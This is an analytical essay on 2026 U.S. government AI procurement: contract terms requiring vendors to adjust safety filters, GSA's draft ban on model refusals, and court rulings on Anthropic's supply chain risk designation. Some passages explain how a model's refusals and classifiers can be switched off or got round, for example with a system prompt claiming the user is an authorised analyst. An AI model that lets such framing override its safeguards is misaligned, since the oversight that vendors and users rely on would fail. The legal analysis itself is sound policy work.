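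*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that legal researcher Charlie Bullock thinks Google's contract requires it to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. Bullock saw no such language in OpenAI's published terms, but cautioned that other parts of that contract might undermine its assurances.

A narrower reading is possible, but Bullock's is probably closer to what the department wanted. Under the narrower reading, Google would only have to make the controls in its ordinary Gemini API work on a classified network. Google calls these controls "safety settings", and customers can already use them to raise or lower the blocking thresholds for categories such as harassment and dangerous content. The settings have no category for mass surveillance, so Google wouldn't have to change a separate filter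 for it. But the reported duty also covers "filters", and the department would hardly have needed a special contract term to get what every developer already has.

Even on his reading, much depends on details missing from the press reports, such as how quickly Google must act and whether it may object to uses it thinks are illegal. It is also unclear whether "settings and filters" includes refusals trained into the model. Google could loosen every filter around Gemini and the model might still decline the analyst's request.

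The agreement reportedly also gives Google no right "to control or veto" lawful operational decisions. This term matters less than it seems to, partly because Anthropic had offered the department language disclaiming any veto over operations and its deal still fell through. A vendor can also accept such a term and argue that a filter it configured months ago isn't a veto of a decision. The duty to adjust filters makes that argument much less useful, because the government can have the filter changed whether or not it counts as a veto.

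### Why "should not" binds less than "shall not"

The agreement mentions Anthropic's two red lines, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the wording Reuters quotes, the system "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" these purposes, but the sentence ends with the qualification "without appropriate human oversight and control".

In a contract, "shall not" creates a binding duty, while "should not" normally expresses a recommendation or an expectation. The government's main procurement rulebook has long treated "shall" as imperative and "should" as an expected course of action that officials follow unless it is inappropriate. Google's agreement may fall outside that rulebook, as prototype agreements do, but the department's lawyers would know the difference between the words.

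If the contract said "shall not" and the department ran a mass surveillance programme on Gemini, Google could allege a breach and might be entitled to stop supplying the model. Under "should not", the department could reply that it had taken the expectation seriously and had a good reason to depart from it. The words "is not intended for" are weaker still, since they only describe what the parties intended when they signed. According to Nolan, experts say the sentence imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon.

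The closing phrase, "without appropriate human oversight and control," seems to apply to surveillance as well as weapons, so the sentence may not even discourage mass surveillance that an officer supervises. The analyst's agency could say its lawyers had approved the work and a person was reading the results.

The sentence could still help Google, because courts look at statements of purpose when another term is ambiguous, and the duty to adjust filters may well be. Google could argue that the parties can't have meant to require removing a filter that blocks a use they had agreed the system wasn't for. The sentence also covers "target selection", which OpenAI's published weapons clause doesn't mention. If it were binding, it would therefore apply to a cloud model that picks missile launchers out of aerial images.

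Google's public statements use similar language. A spokesperson told Axios that the company remains committed to what it called a consensus that AI "should not be used" for either purpose unless people oversee it properly. In a statement to Reuters quoted by Engadget, the company described the deal as API access to its commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure, with industry-standard practices and terms". Neither quoted statement mentions the duty to adjust filters.

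Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He said Google "affirms it can't veto usage, commits to modify safety filters at government request", and relies on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". He may have known the terms from inside the company, which would support The Information's account, but his post closely matches that earlier report and may not be independent evidence. His summary seems right, except that "no legal restrictions" goes slightly too far, because any use still has to be lawful.

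### What other vendors accepted

The public knows much less about the other companies' terms for the Pentagon's classified networks. Nolan reports that xAI agreed to "all lawful use", and that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. She doesn't report whether any of the four promised to change filters on request or kept a right to refuse.

Questions about filters may not apply to some of these companies. Microsoft and Amazon run clouds that host other developers' models, so either might control the servers without having built the safeguards. Nvidia publishes the weights of some of its models. If the department uses one of those, it can run the model without any filter Nvidia recommends, so a promise to adjust filters would be pointless.

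### GSA's draft ban on refusals

GSA published its draft clause on March 6, 2026, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), GSA planned to add the clause, numbered 552.239-7001, to all new and existing contracts on its Multiple Award Schedule. The Schedule is a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies use to buy commercial products. The Department of War can also buy through it, although the January 9 memorandum had already required similar terms in the department's own AI contracts.

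GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is public in full, unlike Google's agreement. It would have given the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". As part of that licence, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the company behind the model. The draft limited this requirement so that nobody had to retrain the model or alter its weights to comply.

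The clause in the GSA draft would also have overridden any conflicting vendor policy, terms or commercial agreement, which answers Tillipman's question about which provision controls when a safeguard blocks a lawful use. OpenAI can argue that a right to use its system for lawful purposes doesn't oblige the system to answer. A vendor bound by the GSA draft could not have argued this, because the draft prohibited the refusal.

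A model company couldn't have avoided the ban by selling through a reseller. The draft made the contractor responsible for the model company's compliance, even if that company had no contract with the government. A contractor offering Claude would in effect have had to guarantee how Anthropic's safeguards worked.

GSA didn't define "discretionary policies". Presumably a block that a statute requires is not discretionary, while a vendor's own ban on lawful surveillance plainly is. Most safeguards are more like the ban. For example, Anthropic chose to build its biology filters, so a health agency could have objected if they blocked its lawful vaccine research. Anthropic might have argued that its limit on autonomous weapons isn't a policy because it reflects what current models can reliably do. But someone still has to decide how much reliability is enough, and under this clause the vendor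 probably wouldn't have made that decision.

The draft's one exception let the two sides revise the licence and the refusal ban in an individual order if both agreed. A vendor whose model an agency badly wanted could have negotiated the ban away, but only one order at a time.

### How the ban would have affected each safeguard

A blocking classifier would have been the clearest violation. The carve-out wouldn't have protected it, because it is separate from the model and a vendor can disconnect it without retraining the model or changing its weights. A classifier is also a model, and narrowing its categories means retraining it, but arguing this wouldn't have helped the vendor much because it could have switched the classifier off for government customers instead. Many vendors would probably have done that, since retraining takes weeks and switching a classifier off can take minutes.

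A ban on refusals might not have covered some designs. When Fable 5's biology classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it. The vendor could have argued that this wasn't a refusal, but the agency would have replied that it had paid for the better model.

A classifier that only records scores, like the one on Claude Gov, would have complied with the ban, but the vendor could hardly have used the scores to enforce its own policy. The draft counted logs and metadata as government data, which the vendor's staff could look at only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident.

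A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. If a vendor's system prompt included an instruction to decline requests for profiles of private citizens, the vendor would have had to delete it. The carve-out wouldn't have applied, because deleting an instruction is a text edit. The deletion might not have changed the model's answer, since a model can decline the same request without being instructed to.

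The carve-out mainly protected trained refusals. If Claude declined the analyst's request because of its training, Anthropic could have replied that only retraining would stop the refusal and that the clause didn't require retraining. An agency might have disputed that only retraining would work, since vendors can often reduce trained refusals without changing the weights, for example with a system prompt explaining that the user is an authorised government analyst. A vendor may also have another model that refuses less, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. The draft didn't make clear whether a vendor had to try these options before relying on the carve-out.

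The ban would therefore have given vendors a reason to enforce their limits through training instead of filters. That would have been worse for both sides, because trained refusals are harder to correct than filters and less reliable at blocking the uses the vendor most wants to prevent.

GSA seems to have expected some safeguards to remain in place. The same draft required contractors to notify the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakened the system's safety guardrails.

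### Industry objections and the June revision

Contractors objected to the draft's refusal ban and to many of its other terms. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, list the main targets as the broad scope, the ban on foreign AI components, the unlimited licence and GSA's use of informal rulemaking. Their law firm, Jenner & Block, had singled out the licence and the refusal ban as serious practical problems for contractors that use commercial AI with built-in guardrails. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), a trade association, wanted GSA to exempt incidental uses of AI and suggested adding the clause only to orders explicitly for AI.

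GSA extended the comment period to April 3 and published a new version on June 17 that dropped both the licence for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and only the commercially available features needed to fulfil it.

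This considerably strengthened the position of a vendor with a filter. An agency that buys a commercial product with a filter included would have a hard time arguing that it had bought an unfiltered one. The vendor's usage policy got less protection, because the clause still prevailed over conflicting commercial terms. If an order's scope of work included the analyst's project and the usage policy prohibited it, the order would probably have taken precedence. The agency would then have had a contractual right to make the request, but the filter could still have blocked it.

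The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence (PSC, 2026). The software industry group BSA separately objected that most of the requirements in GSA's clause concerned measures that the original model developer controls. That objection also applies to safeguards, because a company that resells access to a model can edit its own system prompt but can't retrain the developer's classifier.

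The June draft was stricter than the March draft in one respect, which could have made refusals a contract issue again. GSA's drafts included "unbiased AI principles", based on a 2025 executive order, that require a model to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The March draft only required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to meet these principles, but the June draft required them to "ensure" compliance. An agency could have argued that a model that declines politically sensitive questions isn't neutral. Pullin and colleagues warned that the change had implications for vendors with content-moderation policies, and advised contractors to record when a model declined a query relevant to government work.

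### The clause now in force

GSA issued the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19 for new GSA solicitations. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* both describe the clause in detail, and neither mentions a return of the refusal ban or of the licence for any lawful purpose. GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its procurement rules that applies until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come, so GSA could in principle propose the ban again.

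Contractors also no longer have to "ensure" unbiased output, only to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when it answers factual questions. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that this still leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to try to coerce a vendor, though much less than the earlier drafts did.

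The clause still overrides the vendor's commercial terms, but only where they conflict with it. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) predicts that the industry's concerns about this override will persist. However, a filter that blocks surveillance requests doesn't obviously conflict with anything in the clause.

The final text may also make it easier for a vendor to monitor use. It no longer counts metadata and logs as government data, so a vendor might be able to keep its classifier's scores. But GSA added a definition of "Government Usage Context", which *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support inferences about its nonpublic activities. A list of which analysts triggered a surveillance classifier, and when, would probably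 fit that definition.

The final clause lets the government suspend its use of a model at any time, which gives an agency that dislikes a filter a simpler remedy. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed a performance problem. Suspension doesn't get the analyst an answer from that model, but it may persuade the vendor to reconsider the filter.

### Comparing the terms

The table covers only filters and refusals. Most of the text of the OpenAI and Google agreements is secret, so their entries are less certain than those for GSA.

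| Contract or draft | Who may change the filters? | May the vendor's system refuse a lawful request? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Claude Gov terms, before the February 2026 break | The department and its contractors; Anthropic supplied no blocking filter | The usage policy prohibited some lawful uses, but only trained refusals could block them |
| OpenAI, February and March 2026 | OpenAI, by its own account | Probably, at least for uses the contract prohibits |
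| Google, April 2026, as reported | Google, which must help adjust them when the government asks | Apparently only until the government asks for a change; trained refusals are unclear |
| xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia | Unknown | Unknown |
| GSA draft, March 2026 (never in force) | The vendor, which would have had to remove any that enforced its discretionary policies | No, except for refusals that only retraining could remove |
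| GSA revision, June 2026 (never in force) | The vendor | Yes, because the draft no longer prohibited refusals |
| GSA final clause, October 2026 | The vendor, which must report material reductions in guardrails | Apparently yes, but the agency may suspend use at any time |

Google's reported terms and GSA's March draft would both let the analyst's agency get past a filter. Under the March draft, the vendor would have been in breach the first time its filter blocked a lawful request on policy grounds, so it would have had to remove the filter in advance. Under its reported terms, Google can leave its filter on until the government asks for a change. The agency then has to tell Google at least roughly what it wants the filter to stop blocking, and some agencies might drop a questionable project rather than put that request in writing.

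## How the government can compel or exclude a vendor that keeps its limits

If an agency can't switch off a vendor's filter and has no contract term that makes the vendor change it, the government could still use its wider powers to order the vendor to supply a model on the government's terms, or to exclude the vendor from government work. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both in February 2026. He carried out only the exclusion, so courts have since ruled twice on exclusion but not on compulsion.

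### What the Defense Production Act could require

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept defence orders they can fill, and to fill them before other customers' orders. It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. The Department of War uses the priority power routinely, mostly for weapons and their parts. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, and the government can ask a court to order compliance.

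Hegseth's demand for Claude without the restrictions could mean anything from delivering the same model under new terms to retraining it. The Act fits some of these orders much better than others.

The government would be on the firmest ground if it ordered a vendor to keep supplying a model it already sells. President Trump's post of February 27 included a threat along these lines. He told Anthropic to be helpful during the six-month phase-out, or he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply". (Amodei had already offered, more than once, to help the department move off Claude.)

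The government's power to order the same model without its usage policy is more doubtful. The Commerce Department's regulations under the Act let a supplier reject an order if the customer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was such a term. But it had already loosened that policy for the Defense Department and offered to loosen it further, so the two remaining limits looked more like a bargaining position than a standard term. The government would probably have won this argument. Since Claude Gov had no filter that could block a request, the only limit left would then have been the model's trained refusals.

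If a vendor runs a blocking filter, the government might order it to supply the model without the filter. The same regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item it doesn't supply, and a vendor could argue that it has never sold an unfiltered model. Each exception the vendor makes weakens that defence. Anthropic supplied Claude Gov without a blocking classifier and gives verified security professionals reduced blocking, so a judge might well conclude that it already sells a less filtered Claude.

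Retraining a model to stop refusing is the hardest demand to justify under the Act. The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes work needed to develop a critical technology. The vendor would reply that a model with different behaviour is a new product, and that an order to develop one goes well beyond giving a customer priority. In March 2020, Trump used the Act to direct that General Motors make ventilators, which the company had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to build them with the manufacturer Ventec, so nobody tested whether the Act can force an unwilling company to develop something new.

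Compelled retraining would also be hard to verify, because an inspector can check that a filter is off but could hardly check whether reluctant engineers had done their best to train a model. The department's later fear that Anthropic might poison a future Claude would be more reasonable if it concerned a company retraining its model under threat of prosecution.

### The Apple case of 2016

The best-known attempt to make an American company write software against its will ended without an appeals court ruling. In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone one of them had used, but didn't know the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. In February 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write a version of the phone's operating system without that feature or the delays between guesses, so the FBI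 could try every combination. The FBI needed Apple because iPhones run only operating systems that Apple has digitally signed.

The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court had used that law to make a phone company help install a device that recorded dialled numbers. Apple answered that the phone company had only supplied equipment and lines it already had, whereas Apple would have to write new software, which it estimated would take six to ten people two to four weeks. The Justice Department thought that burden was small for a company of Apple's size. Apple also argued that computer code is speech and that the First Amendment bars the government from compelling it.

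The day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because somebody had shown the FBI another way into the phone. A week later it had the data and dropped the case. In New York, another magistrate judge had refused to order Apple to unlock a drug dealer's phone, reasoning that Congress had never given courts that power. The government challenged the decision, then withdrew when somebody supplied the passcode. The ruling binds no other court, and the case didn't involve new software, because Apple could already extract data from that older phone.

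The Apple litigation therefore left the main question open, and it would be an imperfect guide to orders about classifiers. Apple's best argument was that Congress hadn't authorised the order, but the Defense Production Act expressly authorises government orders, though its limits are unclear. Disconnecting a classifier could also take far less work than the order required of Apple. Retraining one would be more comparable, since Anthropic needed about two weeks to build a new cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5. Apple's free speech argument would apply best to an order to retrain a model, because the government would be telling the company what values to train into it.

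In 2016 the FBI no longer needed Apple's help once it found another way into a locked iPhone. The Pentagon likewise had less need to compel Anthropic once it had signed other vendors. When a vendor's classifier blocks an agency's use, the agency will often be able to find an alternative too.

### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic received two letters from the department designating it a supply chain risk, each under a different statute. The statutes define the term similarly, but the courts decided both cases based on the differences in wording.

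| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed by Congress | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do to the design, operation or maintenance | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Effect on function, use or operation | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
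| What the statute protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy, directly or through contractors |
| Where a company can challenge it | Federal trial court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result for Anthropic | Judge Rita Lin struck it down on August 27 | The court upheld it 2 to 1 on September 25 |

Both statutes require the department to find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" aren't reasonably available.

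### The California ruling

In the case before Judge Lin in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic challenged the § 3252 designation, Trump's order to every federal agency, and Hegseth's post on X, which barred anyone doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Under that ban, a company that sold boots to the Army would have had to stop using Claude for its payroll. Section 3252 does not allow such a ban, which Lin called a secondary boycott.

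Lin also held that Anthropic didn't meet the statute's definition. According to the National Law Review's summary of the ruling, the definition requires an adversary and sabotage or subversion, so it didn't cover a company enforcing contract limits in good faith. The department's own 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The department also conceded that it had made procedural errors, and its records don't show which less intrusive measures it considered.

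On the constitutional question, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for a punishment, the government has to prove it would have done the same thing anyway. Lin found plenty of evidence of that motive. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post. In the memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

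The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term quietly. Lin rejected this for two reasons. First, the same usage limits had applied for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Second, the government's lawyers had argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. If so, signing the contract wouldn't have removed the supposed risk, and the refusal to sign couldn't fully explain the punishment.

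Lin doubted that officials really thought the company was dangerous. On the morning of March 4, the day the designation letters arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin also noted the contradiction Amodei had pointed out between Hegseth's two threats. In April, agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model for cybersecurity.

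The ruling doesn't give Anthropic a right to government business. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her earlier temporary order didn't require it to keep using Claude. She objected to how far the punishment went and to the government's reasons for imposing it.

### Why the D.C. Circuit called training "manipulation"

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, began with how Anthropic makes Claude. The company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological weapons, and to follow a constitution, a written set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom.

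The majority read "manipulate" in a broad dictionary sense. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's later petition quotes the definition as "arrange, operate, or control". In that sense, a company manipulates a model's design by training it to decline a task, and manipulates its function if the model then declines something the department wants done. That satisfies both parts of the definition in § 4713. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that Katsas called this a "certainty" given Anthropic's restrictions, not just a risk.

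Anthropic argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" show that Congress was concerned with hostile acts. The majority answered that "manipulate", which the statute uses twice, doesn't always imply a bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

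The majority also thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would stop Claude from performing functions "that the Department deems contractually authorized and necessary". Because of the word "deems", the department can treat a vendor's resistance as a risk without first proving that the contract permits the disputed use.

Anthropic said the department could simply have ended the contract, which would have done less damage to the company's reputation. According to the National Law Review, the majority doubted this, noting that Anthropic's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion. The majority also let the department make a "clean break" with Claude instead of reviewing each system that used it.

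Section 4713 normally requires the department to warn a company and hear its response before excluding it. The department skipped this by declaring an urgent national security interest. Anthropic (2026) told the court that it didn't receive one determination, dated March 3, until March 19. The majority held that a hearing afterwards was enough. Foretek (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* that the department did consider Anthropic's response and reaffirmed its decision on June 3.

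The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about § 3252, whose wording is narrower. The two courts are much harder to reconcile on the First Amendment. Both knew that the department had kept negotiating after Anthropic spoke out. The D.C. Circuit inferred that the speech hadn't bothered the department and that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing the contract term. Lin inferred that officials wanted to punish Anthropic in public and then quietly make a deal.

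Lin's account better explains the tone and scope of the February posts. But Anthropic's speech is hard to separate from its refusal to sign, because the company was publicly defending the same two limits it wouldn't drop in private. The D.C. Circuit was also reviewing a narrower measure, which covers only the department's systems and contract work.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reports that in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson told Anthropic's lawyer that "for the life of me" she could see no evidence of maliciousness. She had earlier joined two other judges in declining to suspend the designation during the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

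In her dissent, Henderson read "or otherwise manipulate" in § 4713 to cover only manipulation that is intentionally subversive or deceptive. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and this phrase follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She didn't think Anthropic had done anything subversive or deceptive, because it had told the department about its restrictions and argued about them for months.

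She objected that the majority had in effect read the hostile words out of the statute. For example, the word "maliciously" seems to exclude a vendor that adds an unwanted function to its software with good intentions. But on the majority's reading, that vendor has still "manipulated" the design, so the definition covers it anyway and "maliciously" has almost no effect.

The majority reasonably responds that Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs. Congress also replaced "an adversary" in the older statute with "any person", and "subvert" with "manipulate". These changes suggest that Congress wanted a broader law in 2018, but not necessarily one that covers a supplier's openly stated limits. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's own description of the threats it had in mind supports a narrower reading than the dictionary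 definitions do.

Henderson was also concerned about other contractors. Any company that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked would face a choice, she wrote: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She could not agree that Congress intended this. In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, which she distinguished from an American company openly building safety restrictions into its product.

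### Updates, access cut-offs and classifiers

Lawyers who advise contractors quickly noticed that much ordinary software fits the majority's definition. The National Law Review gives the example of an online service that could "deny" the government access because it can cut off customers for not paying. An app developer that can send out updates could "manipulate" the app. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor that won't send staff into a war zone without protection would also be a risk. That example is less convincing because § 4713 is about information technology, but the point about cloud services is sound.

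A definition that covers nearly every supplier leaves the choice of whom to exclude mostly to the department. The government won't exclude every company that updates its software, because it would have no software left to use. To exclude a company, the department must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough, but the D.C. Circuit deferred to the department on both findings.

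A vendor-run classifier that blocks the analyst's request would seem to fit the majority's definition at least as well as Claude's training did. The statute covers manipulating a product's "operation" and "maintenance" as well as its design, and a vendor running a classifier can change what the product does from day to day. The block would also "deny" the agency the use of the model in the ordinary sense of the word.

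The vendor might still have a better case than Anthropic for arguing that the department should have tried milder measures first. If one filter is causing the trouble, the department could ask the vendor to narrow it or exempt one office before excluding the company. A vendor that offered to do this and kept a record of the offer could use it as evidence in court. But the argument would be much weaker if the vendor refused on principle to let the analyst's request through, as Anthropic refused to drop its limits.

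### Neither court ordered a vendor to change its software

Neither Lin nor the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether a vendor must disable a classifier. Claude Gov had none to disable, and both cases were about whether the government could stop buying from Anthropic and stop others from using its products. Excluding a vendor doesn't get the analyst an answer from the model that refused, so the agency has to use a different model.

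At the end of the D.C. Circuit's opinion, the judges weighed the danger of overly constrained models failing in the middle of an operation against the danger of unconstrained models choosing the wrong targets, and concluded that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". The government would surely quote this passage if it tried to compel a vendor. But the judges' reasoning supported letting the department choose what it buys, and it doesn't follow that the department can tell a company what to make. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress or the Constitution. To compel a vendor, the government would need a statute that covers the order, and the Defense Production Act covers some orders more clearly than others.

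Exclusion can still push a vendor to change its filter without legally compelling it to. Before Lin suspended the designation in March, more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers had told the company they were worried about it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which isn't a defence agency. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. A smaller company with more government customers might have given in before any judge ruled.

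### Why exclude Anthropic and hire OpenAI?

The department excluded Anthropic, which couldn't access its deployed model, and on the same day made a deal with OpenAI, which says it will run and update its own classifiers. These choices would be backwards if the department had mainly feared that a vendor might interfere during an operation. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if the vendor doesn't intend sabotage. That concern is reasonable, but it applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic.

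Unpredictability doesn't distinguish the two companies either. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every large language model is a black box in this sense, and in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models.

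The simplest explanation is that OpenAI accepted a contract allowing "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic refused. Officials may have cared most about the principle that a company can't tell the military in writing which lawful things it may do. A filter can look like a technical detail for engineers to sort out later, especially if nobody has built it yet. The D.C. Circuit's account is similar.

The department may also have expected OpenAI to be more accommodating. Altman's hope that the government would put up with an annoying safety stack suggests that he expected to negotiate. The disputed contract text on "minimal refusal rates" suggests that the department was trying to settle refusal rates in advance. If so, the department didn't mind the vendor having control over the classifiers as long as it expected the vendor to use that control as asked.

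Another explanation, which Lin accepted, is that officials wanted to make an example of a company that had criticised them. Amodei gave a more partisan version in the internal memo he wrote within hours of losing the contract. He said the administration disfavoured Anthropic because it hadn't supported Trump and had backed AI regulation.

The department probably stopped working with Anthropic because of the refused contract term, and the public quarrel explains much of what it did next. Ordinary termination would have ended the department's own purchases, and Amodei was offering to help with the transition. The department had one practical reason to go further, since contractors had built Claude into products they sold to it. That could justify removing Claude from defence work, but not forbidding a defence contractor to use it for anything else.

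OpenAI hasn't publicly reported a case in which its classifiers blocked something the department insisted was lawful, so vendors can't conclude from its deal that the government accepts filters.

### The rehearing petition and the California appeal

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to The Vanguard USA, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every contractor. It also cites the lack of notice, a conflict with the circuit's earlier due process decisions, and the evidence of retaliation.

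Full-court rehearings are rare, but this petition has a better chance than most because there was a dissent and another court has ruled the other way on retaliation. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, and thinks it will probably rehear this one. According to Foretek, the government said in its November 18 response that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. This is surprising, because the definition at issue may cover most software companies. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on November 20.

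If the full court agrees to rehear the case, it would normally set aside the panel's judgment, but the designation would stay in force unless the court also suspended it. If the court then adopted Henderson's reading, § 4713 would not cover a vendor that openly ran a filter, though the department could still decline to buy from that vendor.

In California, the government appealed Lin's temporary order in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's August decision replaced the temporary order with a permanent injunction. Another article in the National Law Review, written after the D.C. Circuit's decision, reported no further action in the case, and no appeal of the August ruling seems to have become public since. The government usually has 60 days to appeal a final judgment. That deadline would have passed in late October if the court entered judgment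 on the day of the ruling.

On March 2, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) predicted in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the designation would not last. They were right about the § 3252 designation. The § 4713 designation still keeps Claude out of the department's systems and its contractors' defence work, but civilian agencies remain free to buy it.

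## Who should be able to block a lawful government use

The courts have left the Department of War free to stop buying from a vendor that keeps its limits. Whether a vendor should have such limits is a separate question, and people on both sides use the word "veto" for different things. It can mean refusing to sell a model, selling it on condition that the customer accepts certain limits beforehand, or selling it with a filter that blocks a request in the middle of an operation. An argument for one may not support the others.

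Almost everyone accepts that a vendor may decline to sell. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, but its senior fellow Joel Thayer wrote that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business". Former judges who supported Anthropic pointed out that the department has the same freedom, since "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic" (quoted by KVIA). The main exception was Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

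If the vendor and the department agree on limits beforehand, the department knows about them when it signs and can buy a second model for the work they exclude. A block during an operation may come as a surprise, unless the filter enforces only the limits in the contract, in which case the department could predict every block except false alarms.

### The case for government control

Thayer wants "those most accountable to the American people" to define the terms of war. Voters can remove a president who orders an unjust attack, and Congress can refuse to pay for it. Amodei is unelected, and a chief executive whose classifier blocks the analyst's request answers mainly to a board and investors.

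But voters can't punish what they don't know about. The analyst's project is secret, and the NSA collected phone records in bulk for seven years before the public found out. Thayer could reply that secrecy calls for better oversight by Congress and the courts but doesn't give a company a mandate. (What a vendor's classifier blocks is mostly secret too.) That reply is right, and accountability is a good argument against blocks the department didn't expect. It is a poor argument against limits in a contract, because an accountable official signed the contract and voters who dislike the limits know whom to blame.

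O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, goes further than Thayer. She argues that a company that sells into the defence system and markets itself as indispensable can't then decide when the country may use its technology. Her argument is strongest where the military depends on one vendor, because commanders who have built their planning around Claude can't replace it quickly. That dependence justifies asking for notice and a transition period, which Amodei offered, but not demanding that a vendor allow every lawful use when it stated its limits from the start.

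The most urgent argument for government control is that a badly timed block can kill people, for example during a missile attack.

A model that answers everything can also cause deaths if its answers are wrong. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven, the department's targeting software, correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell to 30% in snow. A defender of government control would reply that an officer can check a doubtful answer but has nothing to check when the model refuses.

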